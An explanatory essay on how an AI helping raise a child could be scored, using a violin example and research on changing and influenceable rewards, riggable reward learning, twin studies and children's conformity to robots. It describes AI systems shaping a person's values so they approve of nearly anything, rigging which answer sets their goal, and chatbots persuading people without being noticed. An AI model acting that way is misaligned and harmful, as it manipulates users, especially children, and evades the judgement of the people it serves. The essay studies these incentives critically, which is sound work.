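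The check might also show that Ana, at thirty, would resent her parents if they had made her continue and also if they had let her stop. Yudkowsky calls this "muddle", and his example is someone who doesn't want a banana after getting one but complains bitterly if there isn't one. In that case, Ana's adult approval can't guide her parents.

But not everything parents do should have to pass this check. A man who left school at ten and has farmed contentedly ever since may not wish he had stayed. That doesn't show that school would have been useless to him, because leaving at ten helped form the judgement he is now using. When both possible adults agree, the AI has fairly good evidence that they are right. When they disagree, the AI can tell that their upbringing has affected their judgement, but not which of them is right.

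### Could the AI average over the likely adults?

If there are many possible Anas, the AI might consult all of them and weight each by how likely she is. Suppose the Ana who becomes a violinist rates continuing 9 out of 10 and stopping 4, while the Ana who stops rates continuing 5 and stopping 8. If there is a 70 per cent chance that Ana will continue, continuing averages 7.8 and stopping 5.2. If the chance is 30 per cent, continuing averages 6.2 and stopping 6.8. Continuing has the higher average whenever the chance is above 37.5 per cent.

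The forecast depends on Ana's parents. They want her to continue and they pay for the lessons, which makes her more likely to become a violinist, so the AI gives the violinist's values more weight. Even if the designers decided to give the parents' hopes no weight, those hopes would still influence the AI through the forecast.

The AI's own plans also affect the forecast. If its support for the violin would raise the chance of Ana continuing to 90 per cent, continuing wins by 8.6 to 4.4, and the AI can conclude that it was right to support the violin. If it supports stopping instead, and the chance falls to 10 per cent, stopping wins by 7.6 to 5.4, and the AI can again conclude that it was right. Either plan leads to a forecast that justifies it. In 2004 Yudkowsky was still thinking about how to stop this kind of circle from becoming an infinite regress in CEV.

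If the AI gave every possible adult the same weight, it wouldn't have to forecast which one the child will become. But it would need a list of possible adults, and there is no natural way to count upbringings. If the list is a violinist and a footballer, the violin path gets half the weight. If the list is an orchestral violinist, a violin teacher and a footballer, the violin path gets two thirds.

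Averaging the values of the adults a child might become can also produce values that none of them would hold. Ana might grow up to be devoutly religious or a firm atheist. An AI that averages the two might plan for a mildly religious woman, whose values would make little sense to either.

### Could it use only what all of them share?

The AI could instead act only where the possible adults agree, much like applying the "coherent" part of CEV within a single life. Nearly all the adults Ana could become will want to be able to read, to have healthy teeth and hands, and to have had people who loved them. They will probably also agree that nobody should have humiliated a nine-year-old over her scales. Where they disagree, the AI would leave the choice open, as Yudkowsky recommends for choices that people haven't made yet.

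This is much safer than averaging, and for babies it may be the best an AI can do. As you'd expect, the shared list looks like what most decent parents already provide. But the violin isn't on the list, and the AI can't keep every option open for Ana. If she stops now, she probably won't join an orchestra at twenty, but practising every afternoon means missing the football.

Requiring every possible adult Ana to agree is also too strict. One of them grew up in a sect that rejects medicine, and she would take healthy teeth off the list. The AI could ignore very unlikely adults, but then it would again have to forecast how likely each one is, and if Ana's family belongs to the sect, this adult isn't unlikely. It could instead ignore adults who had bad upbringings, but then it would need to know which upbringings are bad, and it was consulting the adults to find out how to bring Ana up.

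Agreement among the possible adults can also mislead the AI. In a society where no girl goes to university, every adult Ana that the AI thinks likely may be content with that. The possible Anas are also all adults, so if adults in general undervalue an afternoon spent building a den, consulting a thousand of them won't correct the mistake.

### Could it count only approval that survives the truth?

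The last repair is to tell the predicted adult how she came to hold her views, and to count her approval only if she still approves. Suppose grown-up Ana is glad she kept playing because she remembers begging to be allowed to. Then she learns that she had begged to stop, and that the AI had spent a year quietly praising her playing whenever her interest in football came up. If she is angry, the AI should disregard her earlier approval and drop its plan.

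This repair deals with self-produced approval more directly than the other two. It catches lies and hidden manipulation, since those usually work only while the person doesn't know about them. It would also give the AI a rule that people can understand: don't influence a child in any way you would need to hide from her when she grows up.

The test doesn't catch an upbringing that hides nothing from the child. The woman whose parents trained her to obey can hear the whole story and reply that she is very grateful, because girls who aren't trained turn out badly. Her upbringing gave her both this approval and the standards by which she judges upbringings. The AI could let her reflect for longer or meet people who grew up differently, but it would then be idealising an adult who already has firm views about whom to listen to. Her approval will survive this process better if her training was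 more thorough.

The test may also wrongly reject harmless influences. People fall in love with someone because they missed a train, or take up chemistry because the biology class was full. Finding this out might briefly unsettle them, but few would say they had no good reason to love the person or the subject. The AI would have to predict whether a woman who doesn't exist would be briefly shocked or would change her mind after reflection.

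Both of the adults Ana is likely to become would probably pass the test in any case. The violinist can learn that her father wanted a musician in the family and still be happy that she plays, and the footballer can learn that she might have had a career in music and not mind. Nobody deceived either of them. An honest AI could help with either upbringing and tell her everything afterwards, so the test still doesn't determine which one the AI should support.

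When Ana is thirty, the AI can ask her what she values instead of predicting it. Her answer will come too late for the choice she faced at nine, but it might help a family with a nine-year-old like her, as long as the AI takes into account that Ana could have grown up to have different values.

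## What happens when an AI is scored by values it can change?

An AI that waits until Ana is thirty to ask how well it did has twenty-one years to influence her answer. If its objective is to get the most favourable answer possible, it can succeed by helping her live a good life or by raising her to approve of nearly anything.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Most of its examples involve adults who use chatbots, recommender systems and digital assistants, but the model also fits a child, whose values will change a great deal with or without an AI.

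### A model in which values can change

Researchers often model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI is in some situation, called a state, and chooses an action. A transition rule gives the chance of each possible next state after each action, and a reward function scores every step. The AI looks for the plan with the highest expected total score. In this standard model, the reward function never changes.

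Carroll and colleagues let the person's values change. Their model also tracks the person's value state, and each value state has its own way of scoring. For example, before Ana's violin lesson on Tuesday, the AI can praise her playing, say nothing or suggest a term off. Its action affects what she does on Tuesday, and the model's transition rule lets it affect her value state too, so a year later she may score the same lesson differently. The rule also covers changes caused by her parents, friends and hormones.

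The model doesn't specify which value state should be used to score the plans. This doesn't matter when one plan is best according to every value state the person could reach. If no plan is best according to all of them, the case is normatively ambiguous, and the AI can't identify a best plan until someone decides which value state's scores count. Ana's choice about the violin is normatively ambiguous because the adults she could become disagree about which option is best.

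Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence on a person against a baseline, which is how the person's values would develop if the AI always did nothing. A plan influences the person if it makes their values develop differently. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best-scoring plan influences the person, even if only as a side effect.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, an AI that leaves Bob alone scores 30. An AI that shows him the theories every time scores −100, 100 and 100, for a total of 100. So if the AI simply adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, its best plan is to make him a conspiracy theorist, even though he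 would hate to become one.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI. In the formulas below, xₜ is what happens at step t, including the AI's action, and vₜ is the person's value state at that step, from v₀ at the start to vₙ at the end. R(v, x) is the score x gets under value state v, and Σ sums over all the steps. B(v, t) is the chance that the person would have had value state v at step t if the AI had done nothing.

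| Objective | What the AI maximises | Who does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(vₜ, xₜ) | The person at each moment |
| Final self | Σ R(vₙ, xₜ) | The person at the end |
| Initial self | Σ R(v₀, xₜ) | The person at the start |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σᵥ B(v, t) · R(v, xₜ) | The people she would have been without the AI |
| Constrained real-time | Σ R(vₜ, xₜ), using only plans that keep her values on the baseline | The person at each moment |
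| Myopic | R(vₜ, xₜ) for the current step alone | The person now |
| Privileged | Σ R(vₚ, xₜ) | One value state, vₚ, that the designers choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | No single total. For every reachable v, Σ R(v, xₜ) must be at least as high as if the AI did nothing | Every person she could become |

The last objective also requires the AI to choose, from the plans that pass, one that it can't improve for one value state without making the plan worse for another.

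Some of these objectives resemble ideas from earlier sections. Dworkin's future-oriented consent is close to final-self scoring, because the grown child judges the whole upbringing. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged objective, with an idealised value state nobody will ever reach.

Existing AI systems also use rough versions of these scoring methods. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time scoring, since each click reflects the user's values at that moment. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People rate an answer after it has affected them, which resembles final-self scoring and may help explain why chatbots flatter people. Carroll and colleagues warn that these comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, because the systems' designers mostly weren't thinking about changing values.

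### The violin in numbers

Suppose Ana's life has one childhood period and three adult periods of equal length. In each period she has either a musical life or an ordinary one. If the AI helps her continue with the violin, she has a musical life and becomes a musician. If it helps her quit, she has an ordinary life and becomes a non-musician.

The AI also has a third option, which is to shape her. She quits the violin and has the same ordinary life, but the AI spends her childhood turning her into an adult who is very easily contented. These are the scores that each Ana would give to one period of each life:

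| Who is scoring | Musical life | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as a child | −4 | 3 |
| Adult musician | 9 | 1 |
| Adult non-musician | 0 | 6 |
| Easily contented adult | 0 | 10 |

The totals depend on the objective:

| Objective | Continue | Quit | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 23 | 21 | 33 |
| Final self | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| Initial self | −16 | 12 | 12 |
| Natural shifts, if she would have continued without the AI | 23 | 6 | 6 |
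| Natural shifts, if she would have quit without the AI | −4 | 21 | 21 |

With real-time scoring, the child scores her own childhood and the adult scores the rest. Continuing gets −4 from the child and three 9s from the musician, for a total of 23. Quitting gets 3 and three 6s, for a total of 21. If these were the only options, the AI would help Ana continue. But shaping gets 3 and three 10s, for a total of 33, so an AI that can shape her will do that instead.

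Final-self scoring also favours shaping, and it gives no weight to the child's own view. The musician scores all four periods, so she gives her childhood practice a 9, although she hated it at the time. The contented adult gives her whole life a score of 40. A designer might choose this objective because people often judge their lives more wisely in retrospect, but it gives the AI a strong incentive to shape the adult who will do the judging.

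Scoring by the child's values removes that reason, but the AI then keeps using those values after she grows up. A nine-year-old's dislike of practice still counts against her playing music at forty. If Ana were about to take up the violin again at twenty and come to love it, the AI would have a reason to prevent this. Carroll and colleagues call this problem "reward lock-in".

Scoring plans by the child's values doesn't stop the AI from changing her, either. If Ana would have continued without the AI, both of the best-scoring plans, quitting and shaping, make her a different woman from the one she would have been, so even this objective creates an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues give a more extreme example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet but, as with many nine-year-olds' ambitions, he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that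 uses his original scores will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

A myopic AI considers only the current period. During Ana's childhood, it scores continuing at −4 and the other two options at 3 each, so it lets her stop regardless of what she will want later. Privileged scoring uses the values of whichever Ana the designers pick, so the designers effectively decide whether she continues the violin. If they pick the musician, continuing wins by 36 to 4, and if they pick the non-musician, quitting wins by 24 to 0.

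Under natural shifts, the AI scores Ana's adult periods by the values she would have had without it. If she would have continued, she would have become a musician, and by a musician's values continuing scores highest. If she would have quit, the AI uses a non-musician's values, and continuing scores lowest. When the AI isn't sure which would have happened, it weights the two sets of values by their probabilities, and continuing scores highest if the chance that she would have continued is above about 60 per cent. This avoids the circularity in the last section, where the AI's own plans changed the forecast that justified them, although Ana's parents still affect the forecast.

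Constrained real-time scoring goes further and forbids the AI to move Ana's values off the baseline at all. That rules out shaping, but it also prevents the AI from helping her quit if she would otherwise have continued, because quitting would make her a different adult.

### Why quitting and shaping tie

Quitting and shaping get the same total under every objective in which the same people judge both options. Ana has an ordinary life either way, and no score in the example depends on how she came to enjoy it.

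The model lets people score the AI's action itself, as Bob did when he gave −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Suppose nine-year-old Ana dislikes being shaped and takes two points off her childhood score. Quitting then beats shaping by 12 to 10 under initial-self scoring, and by 21 to 19 under natural shifts if she would have quit anyway. But real-time scoring still gives shaping 31 points, far more than the other options, and her objection would have to be worth more than ten points to change that result. Under final-self scoring, no objection from the child would matter, because the contented adult Ana does all the scoring and doesn't mind what the AI did.

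A small objection can therefore break the ties, but a child may not know there is anything to object to. A four-year-old can't dislike a plan to make her easily pleased if she has never noticed it. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model captures people's wishes about influence only indirectly. They suggest letting people score changes in their own values, which would help a thoughtful fifteen-year-old much more than a baby.

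### Why planning further ahead can reward influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time scoring in a simple case. The person has either their original values or influenced ones, and can't change back once influenced. There are finitely many situations, and actions have predictable results. Suppose that, in the long run, the AI could satisfy the changed person more per step, on average, than it could ever satisfy the original person, by at least some fixed margin. Then, if the AI plans far enough ahead, every best-scoring plan includes changing the person.

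The proof relies on the change lowering the score by a limited amount at first, then raising it for as long as the AI plans ahead. Suppose Ana rates her ordinary life at 6 a year. The AI could spend a year making her easily contented. She would hate that year and rate it −20, but would rate every later year at 10. Over seven years, leaving her alone scores 42 and changing her scores 40. Over eight years, the scores are 48 and 50. Even if she rated the year of change at −200, an AI planning 53 years ahead would get a higher score by changing her.

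Children don't fit the theorem exactly, because they change anyway and could become many different adults. But an AI scored this way has an especially strong incentive to change children's values, since a change in childhood can raise its score for seventy years. The length of adulthood also affects the ordinary choice about the violin. With two adult periods instead of three, real-time scoring favours quitting by 15 to 14. Adding the third makes continuing score higher, despite the child's unhappiness.

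Making the AI short-sighted prevents influence that takes a long time to carry out or pay off, but some harmful influence works immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the site less later. YouTube tried longer planning partly to avoid this. If designers score an AI tutor on how much a child enjoys each lesson, it may learn to give her the answers, and what she failed to learn would count only over a longer period.

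An AI tutor that considers only one lesson at a time can also end up behaving much like one that plans for the whole year. This can happen if it chooses the lesson that it predicts will keep the child using it all year, and its designers keep retraining it on the results.

### Is the contented Ana better off?

A defender of real-time scoring could say that shaping is the right answer. The contented woman really does enjoy her ordinary life more than the non-musician does, and many parents would be delighted to raise a daughter like her.

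Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires two disputed assumptions: that a good life is the sum of its moments, and that scores from different selves are on the same scale. The contented Ana, who gives her life a 10, may be happier than the woman who gives hers a 6, or she may just score more generously. If the designers decide she is generous and halve her scores, shaping falls from 33 to 18 under real-time scoring and from 40 to 20 under final-self scoring. Continuing then scores highest under both objectives, although the three lives are the same as before. An AI that can produce many kinds of adult will also tend to find the ones whose happiness its designers have overestimated.

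Real-time scoring can even lead an AI to act against both a person's original preferences and her changed ones. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. The influence makes her more cheerful, and she then rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. In both states, she prefers to be left alone. But over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 45, so the AI influences her.

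Changing someone against her present wishes isn't always wrong, though. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but her scores are the same as his, so no formula that uses only the scores can do both.

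Teaching a reluctant child to read could have the same scores as indoctrinating the child, so the reason one is acceptable and the other is not must be something other than these scores.

### A test that every possible Ana must pass

Unambiguous desirability avoids comparing one self's happiness with another's. Each possible Ana only has to say whether, by her own scores, the AI's plan is at least as good as the AI doing nothing. The test works well when all the possible selves agree that the present situation is bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't choose between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both think that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either one.

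The test is much less helpful with the violin. If Ana would have continued without the AI, the musician scores quitting at 4 and continuing at 36, so she vetoes both quitting and shaping. If Ana would have quit, the child scores continuing at −16 and quitting at 12, so she vetoes continuing. In both cases the AI has to leave Ana with the choice she would have made without it.

But if Ana would have quit, shaping passes the test. All four Anas give it the same total as quitting, and a plan only has to be as good as doing nothing. Shaping also meets the further condition, since the only other permitted plan is quitting, which isn't better for any of them. So a test that Carroll and colleagues designed to be cautious allows the AI to make Ana easily contented, unless at least one possible Ana objects to the shaping itself.

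The test also gives a veto to everyone the AI could turn Ana into, even if it never would. If a very capable AI could raise her to be a fanatic who thinks girls shouldn't read, that fanatic could veto teaching Ana to read. So the more ways an AI can shape a child, the less the test may allow it to do for her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test will often permit only inaction, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take this as a sign that robustness isn't enough and that designers have to say which changes in people's values are good.

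### What does "the AI did nothing" mean for a child?

Natural shifts, constrained real-time scoring and unambiguous desirability all need a baseline, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to define in practice. Social media researchers have compared recommendation systems with a chronological feed, random posts, other recommendation systems and no platform. How much influence a system appears to have can depend on which comparison they use.

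An adult already has values that she will probably keep for a while if nobody interferes. But a child's development always depends on other people, because somebody has to bring her up. Even if the AI does nothing, someone else is still influencing how she develops.

In Ana's case, the baseline could be that her parents never bought the AI, in which case they would have made her continue with the violin. It could also be that they hired a human tutor instead, as Kanwal and Tran suggest for education, and a sympathetic tutor might have persuaded them to let her quit. The AI would support continuing with the first baseline and quitting with the second, even though Ana, her parents and her talent are the same in both.

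Or it could mean that the AI is in the house but stays silent. If Ana has talked to it every evening since she was four, its silence will mean something to her. She may think it is angry with her, or that it agrees with her parents. Her parents may also have arranged their lives around it, for example by working later, so switching it off wouldn't give her the upbringing she would have had without it.

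Designers also have to choose when the baseline begins. Suppose they reset it every month to what Ana would come to value if the AI stopped that day. The AI could then raise her score for an ordinary life from 6 to 10 in forty monthly steps of a tenth of a point, and each change would look negligible. If the baseline begins when her parents bought the AI, the full four-point change is visible. But by the time Ana is twenty-nine, the AI has to estimate who she would have been after twenty-five years without it, which it can't learn by asking her.

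A terrible baseline can make almost any upbringing look acceptable. Suppose an AI is Ana's only carer, so doing nothing would mean neglecting her. If every person Ana could become would rate a neglected life at −20 a period, then continuing, quitting and shaping would all pass the unambiguous-desirability test. So would many bad upbringings, as long as they were better than neglect.

A bad baseline can also do harm through natural shifts. If Ana's parents would have trained her to obey, the AI is scored by the values of the obedient woman she would have become, so it helps train her to obey. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing an AI's effects with what would happen without intervention isn't good enough where a person's existing course involves discrimination, addiction or violence.

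Designers could use a decent ordinary upbringing as the baseline instead. This seems the most sensible choice for a child, and it would handle both neglect and training in obedience. But it is no longer a prediction of what would have happened without the AI, so the designers would have to say what a decent upbringing is. A baseline was attractive partly because it seemed to spare them that judgement.

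### Choosing whom to ask

An earlier paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), shows the same difficulty from the AI's side. It gives the example of a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. The first parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Becoming a banker is easy and brings 10 points, while becoming a doctor is harder and brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the best-scoring plan is to ask the mother. The child isn't really learning what to want, because the choice of parent determines the answer.

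Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts the learner can't alter, so asking reveals the goal without changing it. In Ana's case, the AI is like the child in the example, and the adults Ana might become are like the parents. When the AI raises Ana one way rather than another, it chooses which of those adults it will ask.

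They also trained simple programs to play this game on a small grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. In one version, the program could predict that both parents would say "doctor". It learned never to ask them, because until it asked, it could count half the banker's reward. It went straight to the money and scored 4.9 points by this count, but −0.1 by the doctor's standard, which was the correct one. An AI that expects a teenager to say no could likewise learn to put off asking her.

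An AI that can't change the odds of having each goal can still make its goal easier to reach. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss, and normally gets its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The swap leaves an even chance that its goal will be a win for white, but the program now only has to lose, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, a rule that an AI must not change the proportion of children who become musicians would still let it choose which children do.

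Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for systems that get their goals at run time. Their remedy is to base the goal on what would have happened if the AI had never been switched on. For example, they imagine telling an AI to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope in that case. The AI can write its own message, but it learns nothing from this about what the person would have written.

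For Ana, the envelope would contain the values she would have had without the AI, so the remedy needs the same baseline as natural shifts. The experiments also needed a baseline, and the researchers set it by specifying that the program would ask the mother by default, which made her answer the correct one. In the runs where the parents might disagree, a program lost points if it asked the father because he was closer. Somebody has to make a similar choice about Ana's upbringing before the AI can treat her values as a fact to discover.

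### Limits and roles

Kanwal and Tran think it is unrealistic to prevent AI from influencing people's values, so they propose limits on how it may do so. One limit caps how far and how fast an AI may move someone's values from a baseline. The violin numbers give some reason to doubt that this cap would be a good defence against shaping.

Each adult Ana's two scores make up her value state, and the distance between two of these women is the sum of the differences between their scores. The non-musician is 4 away from the contented adult, because they disagree only about how good an ordinary life is, and 14 away from the musician. If Ana would have quit without the AI, any cap on distance strict enough to prevent shaping would also prevent the AI from helping her become a musician. The distance between two sets of values doesn't show whether it would be wrong to move someone from one to the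 other.

Kanwal and Tran also require that the person, looking back with her final values, doesn't wish that things had gone differently. The contented Ana easily meets this requirement, as do the musician and the non-musician. They forbid the AI to make a person's factual beliefs less accurate, but it could make someone easily contented without telling her anything false. Shaping a person's values is most likely to violate their requirement that an AI preserve her ability to shape her own future when it is unsure what she wants. This seems the most useful of their ideas for a child, since an AI is nearly always unsure what a child will want. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure this ability and how strict the limits should be.

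*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole societies. It points out that an assistant which adapts to a user's current preferences makes no allowance for changes in the user or in the society around them. Both change while a child grows up. If the same AI helped raise millions of children, it could also change what people regard as an ordinary upbringing, and the next generation's designers might then use that upbringing as their baseline.

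Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a more radical answer in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They think it is unclear what it means to align an AI with one person's preferences once those preferences change. They say an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role, much as a good assistant does. A violin teacher who tried to make her pupils easy to please would be a bad teacher, however happy they became, and we can judge this without comparing the scores their future selves would give her.

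That handles shaping better than any of the eight objectives. It helps less with deciding whether Ana should continue, because good teachers disagree about when to let a child stop. Standards for an AI that does part of a parent's work aren't settled yet either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in such standards to negotiate them. Adults would do the negotiating, though a nine-year-old has more at stake than most of them.

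## How far can an AI shape a child's adult values?

In the violin example, the AI could raise Ana to be easily contented, and she would stay that way for life. Whether a real AI could do this depends partly on how much upbringing fixes an adult's values. Studies of twins give some idea of how well parents pass their own values on to their children.

### How long do parents' efforts last?

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how religious they are, genes probably explain some of the differences between people. If both kinds of twins are equally alike, the likeness probably comes from what researchers call the shared environment, which is what twins share while growing up, such as their parents.

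*Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood* (Koenig, McGue and Iacono, 2008) used this method with female twins in Minnesota. The researchers questioned one group at 14 and 18 and another at 20 and 25 about such things as prayer, church attendance and the importance of religion in daily life. At 14, fraternal twins were as alike as identical twins. Identical twins were just as alike at 25, but fraternal twins were less so. The researchers estimated that the shared environment explained 74 per cent of the differences in religiousness at 14, 55 per cent at 18, 49 per cent at 20 and 30 per cent at 25. The share explained by genes rose from 2 to 46 per cent.

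*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar pattern for political attitudes, using data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence and a survey of adult twins. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the influence of the shared environment grew markedly, while genes had no detectable influence. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among people who had left their parents' home and lasted through adulthood.

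The percentages exaggerate the decline in parents' influence. They describe variance, which is measured in squared units, so the size of the effect depends on the square root. In Koenig and colleagues' model, suppose a girl's shared environment is one standard deviation (a usual measure of how far people differ from the average) more favourable to religion than average. She would be about 0.86 standard deviations more religious than average at 14 and 0.55 at 25, so the effect of her home would have shrunk by about a third. The estimate for 25-year-olds is also imprecise, and the true share of variance could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent.

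Other studies find that parents' influence lasts. Adoption studies help separate this influence from genes, because adopted children usually share no more genes with their adoptive parents than with strangers. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* compares 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, and finds that parents still had an influence beyond their genes on most of the seven attitudes studied. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* finds that shared environment had a large influence on religiousness among Danish twins born between 1970 and 1989.

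In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They expected genes to matter more with age but found no significant increase. For authoritarianism, influences that only the twins shared mattered more in adulthood than in adolescence. The questionnaires were very short and each person answered only once, so the study doesn't overturn the older results, but it suggests that the fading of shared influences with age depends on the attitude and the country.

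Children's values also change a good deal without anyone planning it. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* reports that five-year-olds already have a meaningful understanding of values, and that children's choices become more consistent between five and nine. But according to research reviewed in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, values are least stable in childhood and can shift within months. Koenig and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs about God at 16 correlated only 0.3 to 0.4 with their beliefs at 27, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same rank. So if an AI changed what Ana valued at nine, much of the change might disappear unless the AI kept reinforcing it.

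### What twin studies would miss

No twin in these studies grew up talking to an AI every evening. The estimates show how much the existing differences between homes explain the existing differences between people, so they would miss an influence that reached every home equally. If an AI lowered every child's religiousness by 20 points on a 100-point scale, twins would differ from each other, and from children in other families, exactly as much as before, and a twin study would find no effect. Influences on whole generations do occur. *Uncovering the Source of Patrimonial Voting*, a Swedish twin study, cites evidence that the political and economic conditions people grow up in greatly affect their later views on policy.

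A twin study could also mistake an AI's influence for a genetic one. Kandler and colleagues point out that young adults who lean conservative may choose news and friends that confirm their leanings. Because identical twins tend to make similar choices, a twin study will usually count the result as genetic. An AI that adapts to each child could start this process much earlier. If identical sisters both like rules at four, it might tell them both stories in which the rules turn out to be right. They could grow up stricter than they otherwise would have, and researchers would attribute the difference to their genes.

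The most important difference may arise when people leave home. The genetic influence that Hatemi and colleagues found in people in their early twenties appeared in those who had moved away from their parents. Ana can leave her parents' house at eighteen and keep using the same AI on her phone, though she may tire of it and switch to another company's product. There is no good evidence about what happens to people's values when an AI that advised them in childhood is still helping them choose their friends at university.

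### What a child says in one session

An AI could change what a child says during a session, her habits and attachments over several months, or the values she holds as an adult. Evidence for one effect isn't necessarily evidence for the others, and most experiments so far have studied single sessions.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants heard three others answer before saying which of three lines matched another line in length. On 12 of the 18 trials, the three others all gave the same wrong answer. Among 60 adults, participants went along with human actors but not with three small humanoid robots. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots did worse than those tested alone on the 12 trials where the robots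 were wrong, but not on the other six.

On those 12 trials, 74 per cent of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. That figure leaves out the trials the children got right, so it isn't how often they followed the robots. If they had chosen between the two wrong lines at random, about half of their mistakes would have matched. The experiment had no group in which children answered alongside other children, so it can't show whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates. The children may have deferred to the adult who brought the robots in.

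In *My Doll Says It's OK* (2018), Williams, Breazeal and colleagues tested the moral judgements of 40 children aged four to ten. The children said whether five actions were OK. Two raised moral questions (teasing and hitting another child), and three concerned conventions, such as standing up during story time. Some children then answered again after a talking doll called Cayla said each action was OK. Others heard an adult say so, and a third group had no partner.

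Children who heard the doll changed more of their answers to the moral questions than children with no partner did. The adult had a clear effect only on the questions about conventions. However, only 12 children were in the doll's group, and the researchers made six comparisons of this kind. Neither of the doll's two positive results would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. Some children may also have been testing what the doll would do.

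The doll did much worse at getting children to misbehave. A researcher left each of 31 children with a box and told them not to look inside. Once a minute for five minutes, the doll or the adult encouraged them to look. Eight children opened the box, six of them with the adult. With the doll, children waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children who had no encouragement, and one boy moved the box away and told the doll it was being very naughty.

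Later research broadly supports the age difference. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* summarises the field as showing that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies. *Who will you imitate?* cites evidence that three-year-olds tend to trust people more than robots, and that seven-year-olds tend to do the opposite. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), middle-school pupils trusted chatbots they had built themselves more than the chatbots' quality justified, and high-school pupils were more discerning. But the two groups had different lessons and settings, so age may not explain the difference.

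Current chatbots can also argue, which Cayla couldn't. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later. They didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found it no more convincing than a neutral chatbot that hadn't changed their judgements. The study wasn't about children, and two weeks is too short to show whether such changes would last into adulthood. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that people return to their old views once the conversation ends.

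There is fairly good evidence that a machine can change the simple judgements a child expresses during a session, though the samples are small. The evidence is weaker for moral judgements. A child who says that teasing is OK after a doll has said so may not believe it later that day.

### Habits and attachments over months

American children now use chatbots enough for slower effects to be possible. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In the survey, 36 per cent of nine-year-olds and 73 per cent of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 and nearly half of teenagers used one at least weekly.

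Many of them ask about more than homework. In another Common Sense survey, 49 per cent of young AI users had asked AI for advice about future goals and decisions, and 37 per cent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it (Hews, 2026, *The New Homework Helper, Counselor And Friend?*). So a real nine-year-old in Ana's position might well ask an AI whether to give up the violin.

Surveys disagree on how many children treat chatbots as companions. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12 per cent of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026), 60 per cent of nearly 3,500 teenagers had tried chatbots, and 49 per cent of those users, or about 29 per cent of all the teenagers, had needed emotional or mental health support from chatbots. KJZZ's *Nearly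 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 school pupils, nearly two thirds of whom used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in times of stress.

Pew did its survey in autumn 2025, so some of the gap may be real growth, but the wording probably matters more. A fifteen-year-old told KJZZ that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK after a chemistry test. He could reasonably count that as using AI when stressed without thinking of ChatGPT as a friend.

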